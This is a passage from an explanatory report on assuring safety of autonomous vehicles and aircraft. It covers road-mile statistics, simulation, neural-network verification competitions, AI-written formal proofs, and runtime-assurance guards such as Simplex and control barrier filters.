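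Most updates change only part of the system, so discarding all the earlier miles would be too pessimistic. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) examines how safe driving before a change can support claims about safety after it. If the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old miles are still valid evidence, and probably understate how safe the new version is. But the developer needs separate evidence that the new version is at least as safe, because the old miles cannot show the update's effect.

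If a new software release drove 10 million miles, it would have about 7 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, compared with about 38 for human drivers, so a release that had lost most of the safety advantage would be easy to detect. Human drivers would have only about a 10% chance of a fatal accident over that distance, so we could learn almost nothing about the new release from the absence of one.

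### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Simulation can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Importance sampling makes rare events common in the simulation, then corrects for this by giving each resulting failure less weight.

For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a van on one trip in 100,000, and the car might hit them 1% of the time. An ordinary simulation would need about a billion trips to see 100 such collisions. If engineers make the pedestrian step out on half of all trips, they get 100 collisions in 20,000 trips. Each one then counts as 0.00002 of a collision, because the pedestrian steps out 50,000 times more often in the simulation. The estimate is still one collision in ten million trips, with a random error of about 10%.

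When engineers do not know which situations are dangerous, they can search for them with a cross-entropy method. They run a batch of simulations, find the ones that came closest to failure, generate more like them and repeat. The search is useful even if nobody knows how common the situations are, because each failure it finds is something to fix. To turn the results into a failure rate, engineers need to know how often the situations arise in real life.

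That is where realism matters most. If the pedestrian really steps out on one trip in 20,000, the estimate above is five times too low, and running more simulations will only make the wrong estimate more precise. If low sun blinds a real camera but the simulation leaves out glare, the estimate will omit those failures. The Tulsa simulations of ground avoidance raise a similar doubt, because the researchers had tuned the software to the simulated aircraft.

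Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that rare-event methods generally need a simulator that has been checked against reality. They also cite a call for a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and estimating how much risk remains. Simulation is thus a reasonable source of prior confidence, but that confidence still has to be tested against road experience.

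Salako and Muhammad's study examines what operators must record to learn from operating experience. It uses an invented example of a monitor that can either allow a car's planned move or intervene. The monitor makes 50,000 decisions, all with a single software version, at traffic lights on dry city streets in daylight, at 10 to 15 m/s. It intervenes twice when it should not, misses two real dangers and gets the rest right. An assessor whose log recorded only "four errors" could not tell this monitor from one that missed four dangers. The study finds that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such incomplete records even when they try to use them cautiously.

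It can also be hard to tell which decisions were errors. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To find out, engineers replay the recorded situation in simulation without the intervention, but they may have to guess how other road users would have reacted. The answer depends on the simulation, and Salako and Muhammad leave that uncertainty out of their calculations.

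### Safety performance indicators

Operators need to find out that a safety claim is failing before anyone gets hurt. Safety performance indicators are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim that the developer made before deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a developer who claims that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians. To support this, the developer also claims that the car will stay at least one metre away from them. The car can count every time it comes closer than that, even if it hits nobody.

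Too many breaches by one car may mean its sensors are dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet has too many, the design or the safety argument behind it probably needs to change.

These warnings can arrive much sooner than accident statistics. If a developer predicts one breach per 10,000 miles, a fleet should have about 100 in its first million. If the prediction is right and breaches are independent, a count of 150 would be very unlikely. Over the same distance, human drivers would have only about a 1% chance of a fatal accident. The aircraft goal of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours could be checked the same way. A fleet that flew 50,000 hours in a year should have no more than about 50, and 100 would be clear evidence that the system was missing its goal.

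UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for these indicators. Some researchers want to go further and revise the estimates automatically. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes separate failure estimates for different situations, so that good results on dry roads need not hide a problem in the rain. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes updating confidence in the safety argument itself while the system runs.

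An indicator is useful only if it is connected to harm, and Bishop and colleagues consider this connection a major open problem. A car might always keep its one-metre distance from pedestrians and still drive too fast past a school. The car also measures the distance with its own sensors, so if it fails to detect a pedestrian, it records no breach. Operators therefore need independent checks, such as reviews of recorded video, as well as the car's own count of breaches.

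## What mathematical proof can show

Testing covers only the cases that someone has run or that have happened on the road. In formal verification, engineers state a property exactly, write a mathematical model of the system, and prove that the property holds in every case the model allows. A valid proof rules out even a fault that would take 5,000 years of operation to appear, as long as the model includes the part of the system where the fault lies.

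Aviation regulators already take roughly this approach. Collins Aerospace, which has worked on learning software for aircraft, says civil certification is based on the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

A proof shows how a system will behave only in conditions that match the proof's model. A proof that a car can stop in time on a dry road is still valid when it rains, but it doesn't show that the car can stop in time on the wet road.

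### A proof about a very small network

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sums through simple units. The most common unit, called a ReLU, is "on" when it receives a positive number, which it leaves unchanged, and "off" when it receives a negative one, which it turns into zero.

Take an invented network that controls a car's speed. Its inputs are the nearness of an obstacle, *x*₁, and the speed at which the car is closing on it, *x*₂, both scaled from 0 to 1. It has two ReLU units and one output:

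*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₂ − *h*₁

The network's output *y* brakes the car when positive and accelerates it when negative. The property to prove is that *y* is never negative, so the network never accelerates the car.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each unit. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does *h*₂. The lowest output these ranges allow is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the proof fails.

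This does not mean that the network ever accelerates. The network cannot have *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 0 at the same time, because the first requires *x*₁ to be 1 and the second requires both inputs to be 0. Interval bounds miss this because they ignore that both units share the same inputs.

Most of the best tools use straight lines instead of fixed ranges. Here *h*₁ is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2, and *h*₂ always equals *x*₁ + *x*₂. Subtracting the bound on *h*₁ from *h*₂ shows that *y* is at least (*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 1)/2, which is never below −0.5. This bound is tighter than the one from fixed ranges, but still not tight enough for a proof.

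The remaining uncertainty comes from *h*₁, which can be on or off, so the tool splits the problem in two:

- If *h*₁ is on, *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is never negative.
- If *h*₁ is off, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is never negative either.

Every possible input falls into one of these cases, so the property holds. If the property had been that *y* never exceeds 1.5, the tool could have disproved it with a counterexample, such as the output of 2 when both inputs are 1.

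Ten units that could each be either on or off can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools therefore split only these uncertain units, and drop a case as soon as the bounds settle it. A tool that runs out of time returns "unknown".

### From ACAS Xu to much larger networks

The field's classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers, to issue its turn advisories. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property to check is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

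The original attempts to verify ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per case, many of them in a second or two. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure means that at least one input violates the property, which need not lead to a collision.

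The competition had 13 tools and 3,618 cases in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of those in the main track. Some of its results show how much the difficulty varies (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network):

| Task | Parameters | Property | Time limit per case | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about advisories | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Safety filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
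| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes do not change the class | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes do not change the sign | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Image recognition with VGG-16 | 138 million | Pixel changes do not change the class | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

Factors other than size also make proof difficult. The small transformers, which use the same kind of design as language models, have less than a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, but 77 of their cases remained unsettled. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign cases. The winner settled 36 of them, each by finding a small change that made the network misread the sign.

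Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. One network in the competition correctly classifies 57% of ordinary test images and provably keeps the right answer under small pixel changes for 35%. A similar network reaches 84% and 66% when the allowed changes are smaller, which would still be too low for driving a car.

The tools make mistakes. The organisers marked at least one answer wrong for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. Most of the wrong answers came from one unfinished tool, whose developer partly blames a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which came second, had no wrong answers, although its developers built it in two months by having an AI coding tool write the program.

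If a tool falsely claims that a network violates a property, anyone can expose the error by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but a false claim that the property holds may go unnoticed. In one competition, a tool reported that the property held in all 200 transformer cases, far more than the winner could prove, and scored full marks because nobody refuted it. But the designers of that test had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and the organisers found ten errors by the same tool elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

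Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a case very close to the limit can have a different outcome on real hardware.

### Why correct decisions can add up to a crash

The ACAS Xu properties concern a single decision, but a controller makes many, and each one changes the situation for the next. Suppose an aircraft could avoid an intruder by turning either left or right, as long as it held the turn. If the network alternates between advising left and right, each advisory is defensible on its own, but the aircraft flies almost straight ahead and collides with the intruder.

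Closed-loop reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states, works out every command the network could give in them, calculates the set of states that could follow, and repeats the process from there. If none of these sets includes a dangerous state, the system is safe for the period covered.

The exact sets quickly become too complicated to calculate, so tools replace each one with a slightly larger set of a simpler shape. This over-approximation can cause false alarms but not missed dangers. However, each step starts from the enlarged set produced by the previous step, so the excess can accumulate.

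A simple interval calculation can fail to prove that a good controller keeps a car on the road. If a car starts up to 1 m from the centre of its lane, on either side, and its controller halves the offset at every step, the car is within 1 mm of the centre after ten steps. The interval calculation combines any position from −1 to 1 m with any correction from −0.5 to 0.5 m, even though the correction depends on the position. The calculated maximum offset is therefore 1.5 m after one step and 58 m after ten, which is too large to prove that the car stays on the road.

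Better methods track how the correction depends on the position, though with a neural network some excess usually remains. If each step made the set 5% too wide and nothing shrank it, the set would be 1.6 times its true width after ten steps and about 130 times after a hundred, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. A controller that pulls the car back strongly enough can cancel this growth. Engineers can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately, which takes more computing time.

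They can avoid the build-up altogether if they find a safe set, which is a set of harmless states that the system never leaves. They prove that one step from any state in the set ends in the set, and the same proof covers every later step. Engineers use similar proofs for simple backup controllers. On 12 problems of this kind in the 2026 competition, each with two to six state variables, three tools proved six and refuted the other six.

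Another group of problems tested whether a small drone's controller would always bring it back towards a stable state. The two best tools settled all 80 problems, and the property held in 68. The problems modelled the drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

Closed-loop verification attracts fewer tools. *ARCH26* (2026) reports that four took part in its competition for neural-network control systems, on 12 benchmarks.

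### Proofs written by Claude

Conventional software is usually easier to specify than a neural network, but proofs about it used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a large drop in the effort formal verification requires. Working with Theorem, a formal-methods company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

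The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The formal properties were based on the project's existing small test programs, each of which feeds an input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that 239 of these programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Ordinary testing could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

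Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports 180 million lines of proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Nobody could read a proof that long, but a proof checker can verify it. The checker is a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense the model writes, and the model has to try again. People do not need to trust Claude, but they do need to trust the checker and to read the property being proved and the model of the computer.

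OpenNET reports that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A program that can crash cannot be validly proved crash-free, so a failed attempt at a proof can reveal the fault.

These proofs cover a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, but most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program as Linux runs it. That project also combined AI models with expert guidance. Both projects verified compiled code, so mistakes cannot go undetected if they are introduced by the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions.

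### What cheaper proofs leave untouched

Cheaper proofs make it practical to verify far more of the conventional code in a fast system. That could include the guard that checks an AI's commands, the code that reads incoming messages, or the software that loads a terrain map. Developers could also repeat the proof after each update, which would help when old test results no longer apply.

But code can run without crashing and still give the wrong output, as an image library would if it returned a blank picture every time. Claude also proved that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows the published standard for its data format, which is a stronger property. Few parts of a self-driving car have a standard that exact. A fast system would also need a separate proof that its code finishes within the time allowed, which depends on the hardware.

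Someone still has to choose the right property to prove. Engineers could probably have proved that the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS function lowered the nose whenever its sensor reported a high angle of attack, and the aircraft would still have crashed. AI can suggest properties and look for gaps in them, but a proof checker cannot determine whether a property is the one people needed.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

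Some researchers want to extend proof from individual programs to the effects of AI on the world. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others set out this plan in 2024 under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI". It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

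The guarantee may be a probability, such as a chance of serious harm below one in a million. Under the plan, the verifier can check a proposed action or a simpler controller that the AI has designed, so no one needs to understand every part of the AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative". They argue that ruling out faults requires a thorough understanding of the system, its requirements and its surroundings, which they consider infeasible at present for machine learning. For the same reason, they rely mainly on fault tolerance.

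They wrote this before the October 2026 proofs. A verifier that depends on enormous proofs no longer looks far-fetched, at least for conventional code. The world model and the specification are harder to defend, as the example of a self-driving car shows.

### Can anyone specify "there is a pedestrian"?

The plan's proponents are right that much of safe driving can be specified once the objects are known. If the world model gives each pedestrian a position and a top speed, for example, engineers can state exactly that the car must always be able to stop before any point a pedestrian could reach, and then prove that a braking rule achieves this.

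The difficult step is getting from the camera image to the pedestrian in the model. Nobody has a formula that separates all images with a pedestrian from all images without one, so developers train networks to do it.

The verification competition includes two partial substitutes. One is an object-detection test in which tools try to prove that a network still finds the same object after any small change to a picture's pixels. The winner proved 66 of 72 cases, but the test used a simplified detector and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Each proof also covers only near-copies of one picture, so a picture of a pedestrian crouching behind a pushchair would need its own proof.

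The other test uses a second network to define the images. This network draws the view from a car for any chosen distance to the vehicle ahead, and four other numbers vary the surroundings. The tools check whether a network that estimates the distance from the drawing is approximately right. The best tools proved eight of the 21 cases and refuted 12. This is a small version of what Guaranteed Safe AI proposes, and the property is exact. However, "a vehicle 20 m ahead" means whatever the second network draws for 20 m, so the proof does not cover fog if that network never draws it.

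A more modest approach is to specify what the perception component must report. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a report of "pedestrian" should also include the evidence for it, the place and time it applies to, its uncertainty, and the conditions in which the component is expected to be reliable. If those conditions do not hold, the component should report "unknown". Engineers can then prove that the car responds safely to every possible report, including "unknown".

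Designers can sometimes avoid the word "pedestrian" by requiring the car to brake for any solid object in its path. This rule is easier to specify, but the car may then brake for a steel plate in the road.

On this test, "speculative" is a fair description of any plan to guarantee safe driving on open roads, but too harsh for software whose inputs and correct outputs people can define completely. A world model can include the chance that the camera misses someone, as proponents may point out, but engineers have to measure that chance through tests and road experience, with the limits of both. If the perception component misses one in 10,000 pedestrians in the car's path, even a perfect proof about the brakes cannot bring the car's failure rate for pedestrians in its path below one in 10,000.

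## Runtime assurance: a simple controller that can overrule a complex one

When nobody can prove that a complex controller is safe, engineers can pair it with something simpler that they can prove things about. Runtime assurance does this with four parts:

- The **primary controller** does the main job. It may be a neural network, a large planning program or a human pilot.
- The **monitor** checks the state of the system, and often the command that the primary controller has just issued.
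- The **switching rule** uses the monitor's result to settle which controller's command goes through.
- The **backup controller** does something simple that keeps the system out of harm, such as braking to a stop.

In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the primary controller, the terrain check is the monitor, and the automatic pull-up is the backup. Engineers have reinvented this arrangement many times, and Hobbs and colleagues list safety filtering, sandboxing and active safety among its other names.

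### Why the primary controller can stay unproven

If the monitor, the switching rule and the backup controller all work, the backup takes over while it can still save the system, whatever the primary controller commands. This argument does not depend on how the primary controller works internally, so it applies equally to a neural network and to a program that issues random commands. Developers can also update the primary controller without repeating the proof.

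If any of the other three parts fails, nothing stops a dangerous command, so these parts need the highest assurance. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that a complex function working alone must meet the whole safety requirement. If a monitor can cut off the function's output, designers can develop the monitor to level A and the function only to level C. When the system has a backup controller instead, aviation guidance lets designers develop the primary to level A and the backup to level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels if the primary uses machine learning.

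The primary controller still has to be reasonably good. If its errors and the guard's failures are independent, then

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the guard fails to stop one

Take a limit of one accident in a billion hours. If the primary controller issues a dangerous command every 100 hours, the guard may fail only once in ten million times. If the dangerous commands come every 10,000 hours, the guard may fail once in 100,000 times, which about 300,000 successful tests in a row could demonstrate with 95% confidence. (These figures are only for illustration.)

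A guard also adds cost, parts that can break, and another target for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one when a simple controller could do the whole job or when engineers can exhaustively verify the primary controller.

### How far from the wall is far enough

The monitor has to check that a car heading for a wall still has room to stop, not just that it hasn't hit the wall. At 100 mph, a car with brakes that slow it at 8 m/s² needs 125 m to stop, so a car two feet from the wall at that speed would hit it even if it braked immediately.

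Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the car's speed towards it and *a* the strongest braking available. The car takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/2*a*. The safe set consists of the states where

*d* ≥ *v*²/2*a*

Engineers usually write this as a margin, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*, which must not fall below zero. Under full braking the margin stays constant, because the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate. A car that brakes fully while *h* is zero or more therefore never leaves the safe set.

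Sensing, computing and applying the brakes all take time. If they take τ seconds in total, the car first covers another *v*τ, and the condition becomes

*d* ≥ *v*τ + *v*²/2*a*

which gives the 29 m of the earlier braking example for a car at 20 m/s with a delay of 0.2 seconds.

The delay has to be the longest that can occur. Suppose the sensors update every 50 milliseconds, the monitor takes up to 80 to compute its answer, and the brakes take 70 to respond. If a single computation takes 300 milliseconds instead of 80, the brakes come on 4.4 m late and the car hits the wall at 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h, however low the average computing time is. The monitor's worst-case computing time is therefore a safety requirement, and developers have to establish it on the hardware the car will use.

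The formula also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty primary controller may be accelerating the car. At 3 m/s² of acceleration, the delay uses up 5.6 m of margin instead of 4 m.

### Switching or filtering

The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Its rule has two cases:

- If *h* ≤ ε, use the backup controller's command.
- Otherwise, use the primary controller's command.

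The threshold ε must be at least as large as the margin the system could lose before the backup takes effect, which is 5.6 m for the accelerating car. Hobbs and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round in their main example. As printed, their rule would use the backup while the car had plenty of room and the primary controller near the wall, but their explanation makes clear that they mean the opposite.

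Simplex is simple to verify, but its interventions are abrupt. A control barrier filter changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. Many times a second, it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose *u* to minimise (*u* − *u*ᵈᵉˢ)², subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*

Here *u*ᵈᵉˢ is the acceleration the primary controller requests, *u* is the acceleration the car will get, and *k* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The constraint lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the margin never becomes negative. If the car steers as well as brakes, the filter minimises the sum of the squared differences between the requested and actual commands. Hobbs and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of *h* in place of *kh*, as long as they are zero when *h* is zero.

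For the car, the margin changes at a rate of −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*), so the constraint becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1)

The table compares the two methods for a car travelling at 20 m/s, with *k* set to 1 per second and ε to 4 m. The filter's figures leave out delay for simplicity.

| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | Barrier filter allows | Simplex allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | acceleration up to 6 m/s² | any command |
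| 45 m | 20 m | constant speed or braking | any command |
| 40 m | 15 m | braking at 2 m/s² or more | any command |
| 30 m | 5 m | braking at 6 m/s² or more | any command |
| 29 m | 4 m | braking at 6.4 m/s² or more | full braking at 8 m/s² |

The filter is smoother, but it starts to interfere 16 m earlier. Doubling *k* would delay its first braking until 35 m from the wall and make the braking build up faster. The better choice depends on how disruptive an intervention is. Passengers would probably prefer the filter, but an F-16 pilot on a low-level mission would be annoyed by a system that kept nudging the stick, and might switch it off.

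Filters work well when nobody can check the primary controller in advance. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, lets people anywhere upload code to drive its swarm of small robots. Its operators run the code without verifying it, and a barrier filter changes the commands just enough to prevent collisions, so the experiment stays as close as possible to what the user wrote.

### Computing the safe set beforehand or during operation

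The car's safe set can be written in one line of algebra. An aircraft's safe set depends on its speed, attitude, height, the terrain and many other factors, and calculating it beforehand may be impossible. Where engineers can calculate it, the methods often produce a set much smaller than the real one, so the guard intervenes when it doesn't need to.

The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation. At each step, the monitor predicts where the primary controller's command would take the system, then simulates the backup controller from there. It accepts the command if the simulated path avoids every hazard and ends in a state the system can safely maintain. A car could stop off the road, a fixed-wing aircraft could circle in clear air, and a spacecraft could settle into a safe orbit.

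If the check fails, the system carries out the backup manoeuvre from its current state, which passed the same check one step earlier. Auto GCAS works this way, and the manoeuvre it simulates is a roll and pull-up.

This method works better in changing surroundings, because engineers can update the map or the simulation without recalculating a whole safe set. The backup controller also no longer needs the highest assurance if a trusted monitor checks every recovery path before the system relies on it. Even a neural network can then propose the paths. When the network fails to find a new one, the system follows the last path that passed.

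Simulating the recovery during operation takes more computing, which lengthens τ, and relies more on prediction. Small errors grow along a simulated path, so a ten-second recovery is harder to predict than a two-second one. The monitor also checks only separate points along the path. At 20 m/s, checking every half second leaves gaps of 10 m, wide enough to miss a parked car unless the monitor adds a buffer.

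### Handing control back

After an intervention, the guard needs a rule for returning control. An *unlatched* guard returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the system switch back and forth. Suppose the car's brakes are slightly stronger than modelled, so the margin grows a little during braking. The guard releases the car, the primary controller accelerates towards the wall, and the guard brakes again a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter", and note that it can wear out equipment and disturb passengers.

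Designers can reduce chatter by requiring a larger margin to return control than to take it, or by blending the two commands near the boundary. They can also use a *latched* guard, which keeps control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other guards keep control until a person resets them.

A strict release condition can leave the system stuck, however. In the ideal model, full braking keeps the car's margin constant, so a guard that releases control only at a larger margin would hold the car in front of the wall indefinitely. The designer has to provide a way out, such as letting the primary controller reverse.

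### The aviation standard

Aviation has had a standard for this architecture since 2017, when the standards body ASTM published F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. That edition covered only uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops that restriction from its title and presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. According to its introduction, ASTM intends it for unassured functions and for off-the-shelf products not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

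The ASTM standard includes requirements for finding the safe boundaries and working out how much the guard covers. It also requires the components to meet a level of rigour set by a safety assessment of the particular system, so a guard that keeps a small drone over an empty field could need much less evidence than one that protects an airliner. Hobbs and colleagues say the standard's first edition followed the Simplex pattern, while the second also allows for filters.

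### NASA's machine-checked framework

A standard can tell engineers what to show, but they still need a way to show it. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, provide one for Simplex designs. The NASA team proved a general safety rule in the proof checker PVS. The rule leaves the primary controller as a black box and requires engineers to prove three things about their own system:

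1. It starts in a safe state, with either the monitor's condition satisfied or the backup able to take over.
2. Whatever the primary controller does between checks, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the backup can still take over.
3. From any state where it may have to take over, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

If the backup can return control to the primary controller, engineers must also prove that it does so only where the monitor would let that controller operate. A separate rule helps them show that some sequence of events leads back to such a point, but not that every sequence does.

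The framework assumes that the monitor checks at least once every τ seconds, so the checking interval becomes part of the proof. In one example, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, and the backup controller moves one of them sideways. To keep them at least *D* apart, the backup must take over unless the distance between them is more than

*D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*))

where *V* is each drone's top speed and *A* is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time needed to move *D* metres sideways, and the drones approach each other at up to 2*V* in the meantime. With *D* = 10 m, *V* = 15 m/s and *A* = 5 m/s², a monitor that checks every 0.2 seconds needs 76 m. One that checks every half second needs 85 m.

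In another example, a drone follows a leader, and the printed formula for the gap between them appears to be wrong. If *V* is now the largest possible difference in speed between the two, the follower needs a gap of *D* + *V*τ + *V*²/2*A*, the same as the wall formula. The published expression simplifies to *D* + *V*²/2*A* − *A*τ²/2, so the required gap shrinks as the checks become less frequent, when it should grow. For a speed difference of 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and checks every half second, the published expression adds 9.4 m to *D*, but the follower needs an extra 15 m.

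This may be only a misprint, because the checked proofs are in separate files. But an engineer who copied the formula from the paper would build an unsafe guard, as would one who copied the reversed inequality from Hobbs and colleagues. A proof checker cannot catch a mistake in copying the rule into a paper or a product.

The examples also use simple equations of motion, and Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of putting such a guard into an industrial system. Still, the proof effort in the follower example revealed an upper limit on the time between checks that the design had to stay within.

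### Guarding a whole journey

A car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested whether a guard could also prevent this kind of failure. In their simulator, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They inserted faults into the high-level commands, so that the planner might skip a checkpoint or choose a route the car could not finish.

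Their guard simulates each command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision or if the mission would become impossible. The backup controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. Tsai and Hariri compared six configurations, with 108 faulty runs for each:

| Configuration | Missions completed | Restricted-zone violations | Backup activations per run |
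|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Checks mission rules in the current state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving dangers only | 48% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, an existing collision-avoidance method | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, for driving dangers only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving dangers and mission failure | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The completion rates have a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so only the last configuration clearly stands out. It unsurprisingly beat the three guards that had no information about the mission. The comparison with the current-state monitor is more informative, because that monitor did check mission rules. It activated the backup 30 times per run, but runs with it completed no more missions than runs with no guard, because it checked only the current state and often reacted after the mission could no longer be saved.

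The full guard completed 52% of missions when it looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. Looking eight steps ahead added almost nothing. In fault-free runs, the guard also rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These rejection rates vary erratically, and the accompanying success rates are all multiples of one sixth, so the rates probably come from very few runs.

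The guard also worked with a learned controller. A neural network that someone else had trained for highway driving completed 28% of 36 missions by itself, 25% with a guard against driving dangers only, and 75% with the full guard.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite the full guard. The backup activated in all of them, and 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety. They conclude that the main weakness is recovery, not detection. This is mostly right, although the guard detected the mission problem late or not at all in nine of the 30. The guard is limited by its backup manoeuvre, and slowing down in the same lane, though easy to program, may not be safe in dense traffic.

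### When the backup cannot save the system

Some systems have no safe backup. If a missile defence system is unsure about a target, holding fire may let a missile through, and firing may kill a friendly crew. A monitor can still limit where and when the system fires, but it has no action that is safe whether the target is hostile or friendly. A system can also lose its backup temporarily. A car can normally stop, but stopping in a tunnel with a lorry close behind may cause a crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car out of situations where it might need to stop suddenly but couldn't do so safely, which may mean keeping it out of the tunnel until the lorry is farther back.

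Even a good backup fails if the model it relies on is wrong. In the earlier braking example, the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on the wet road. A guard that assumes 8 m/s² takes control 29 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at 14 m/s.

Engineers can guard against this by requiring the safety condition to hold for every value in a stated range. For the car, they could assume the weakest plausible braking and have the simple controller take over at 54 m. On a dry road, that is 25 m earlier than necessary, which would cause many nuisance activations. They could instead have the car estimate the road's grip as it drives, but the safety condition would then depend on that estimate, and an error in it is as dangerous as an error in the original model.

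Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties are impossible to monitor because they depend on something the system cannot observe or take too long to check. Engineers can set some of the guard's thresholds from test results instead, but testing does not prove that those thresholds are safe. Even a guard with correct logic can make the wrong decision if its sensor data is wrong.

### Faults that reach both the controller and its guard

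Multiplying the rate of dangerous commands by the probability that the guard misses one gives the accident rate only if the primary controller and the guard fail independently. If the primary controller issues a dangerous command every 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 1,000 of them, the result is one accident per million hours. If 1% of the dangerous commands come from a fault that also disables the guard, the rate rises to about 11 per million hours.

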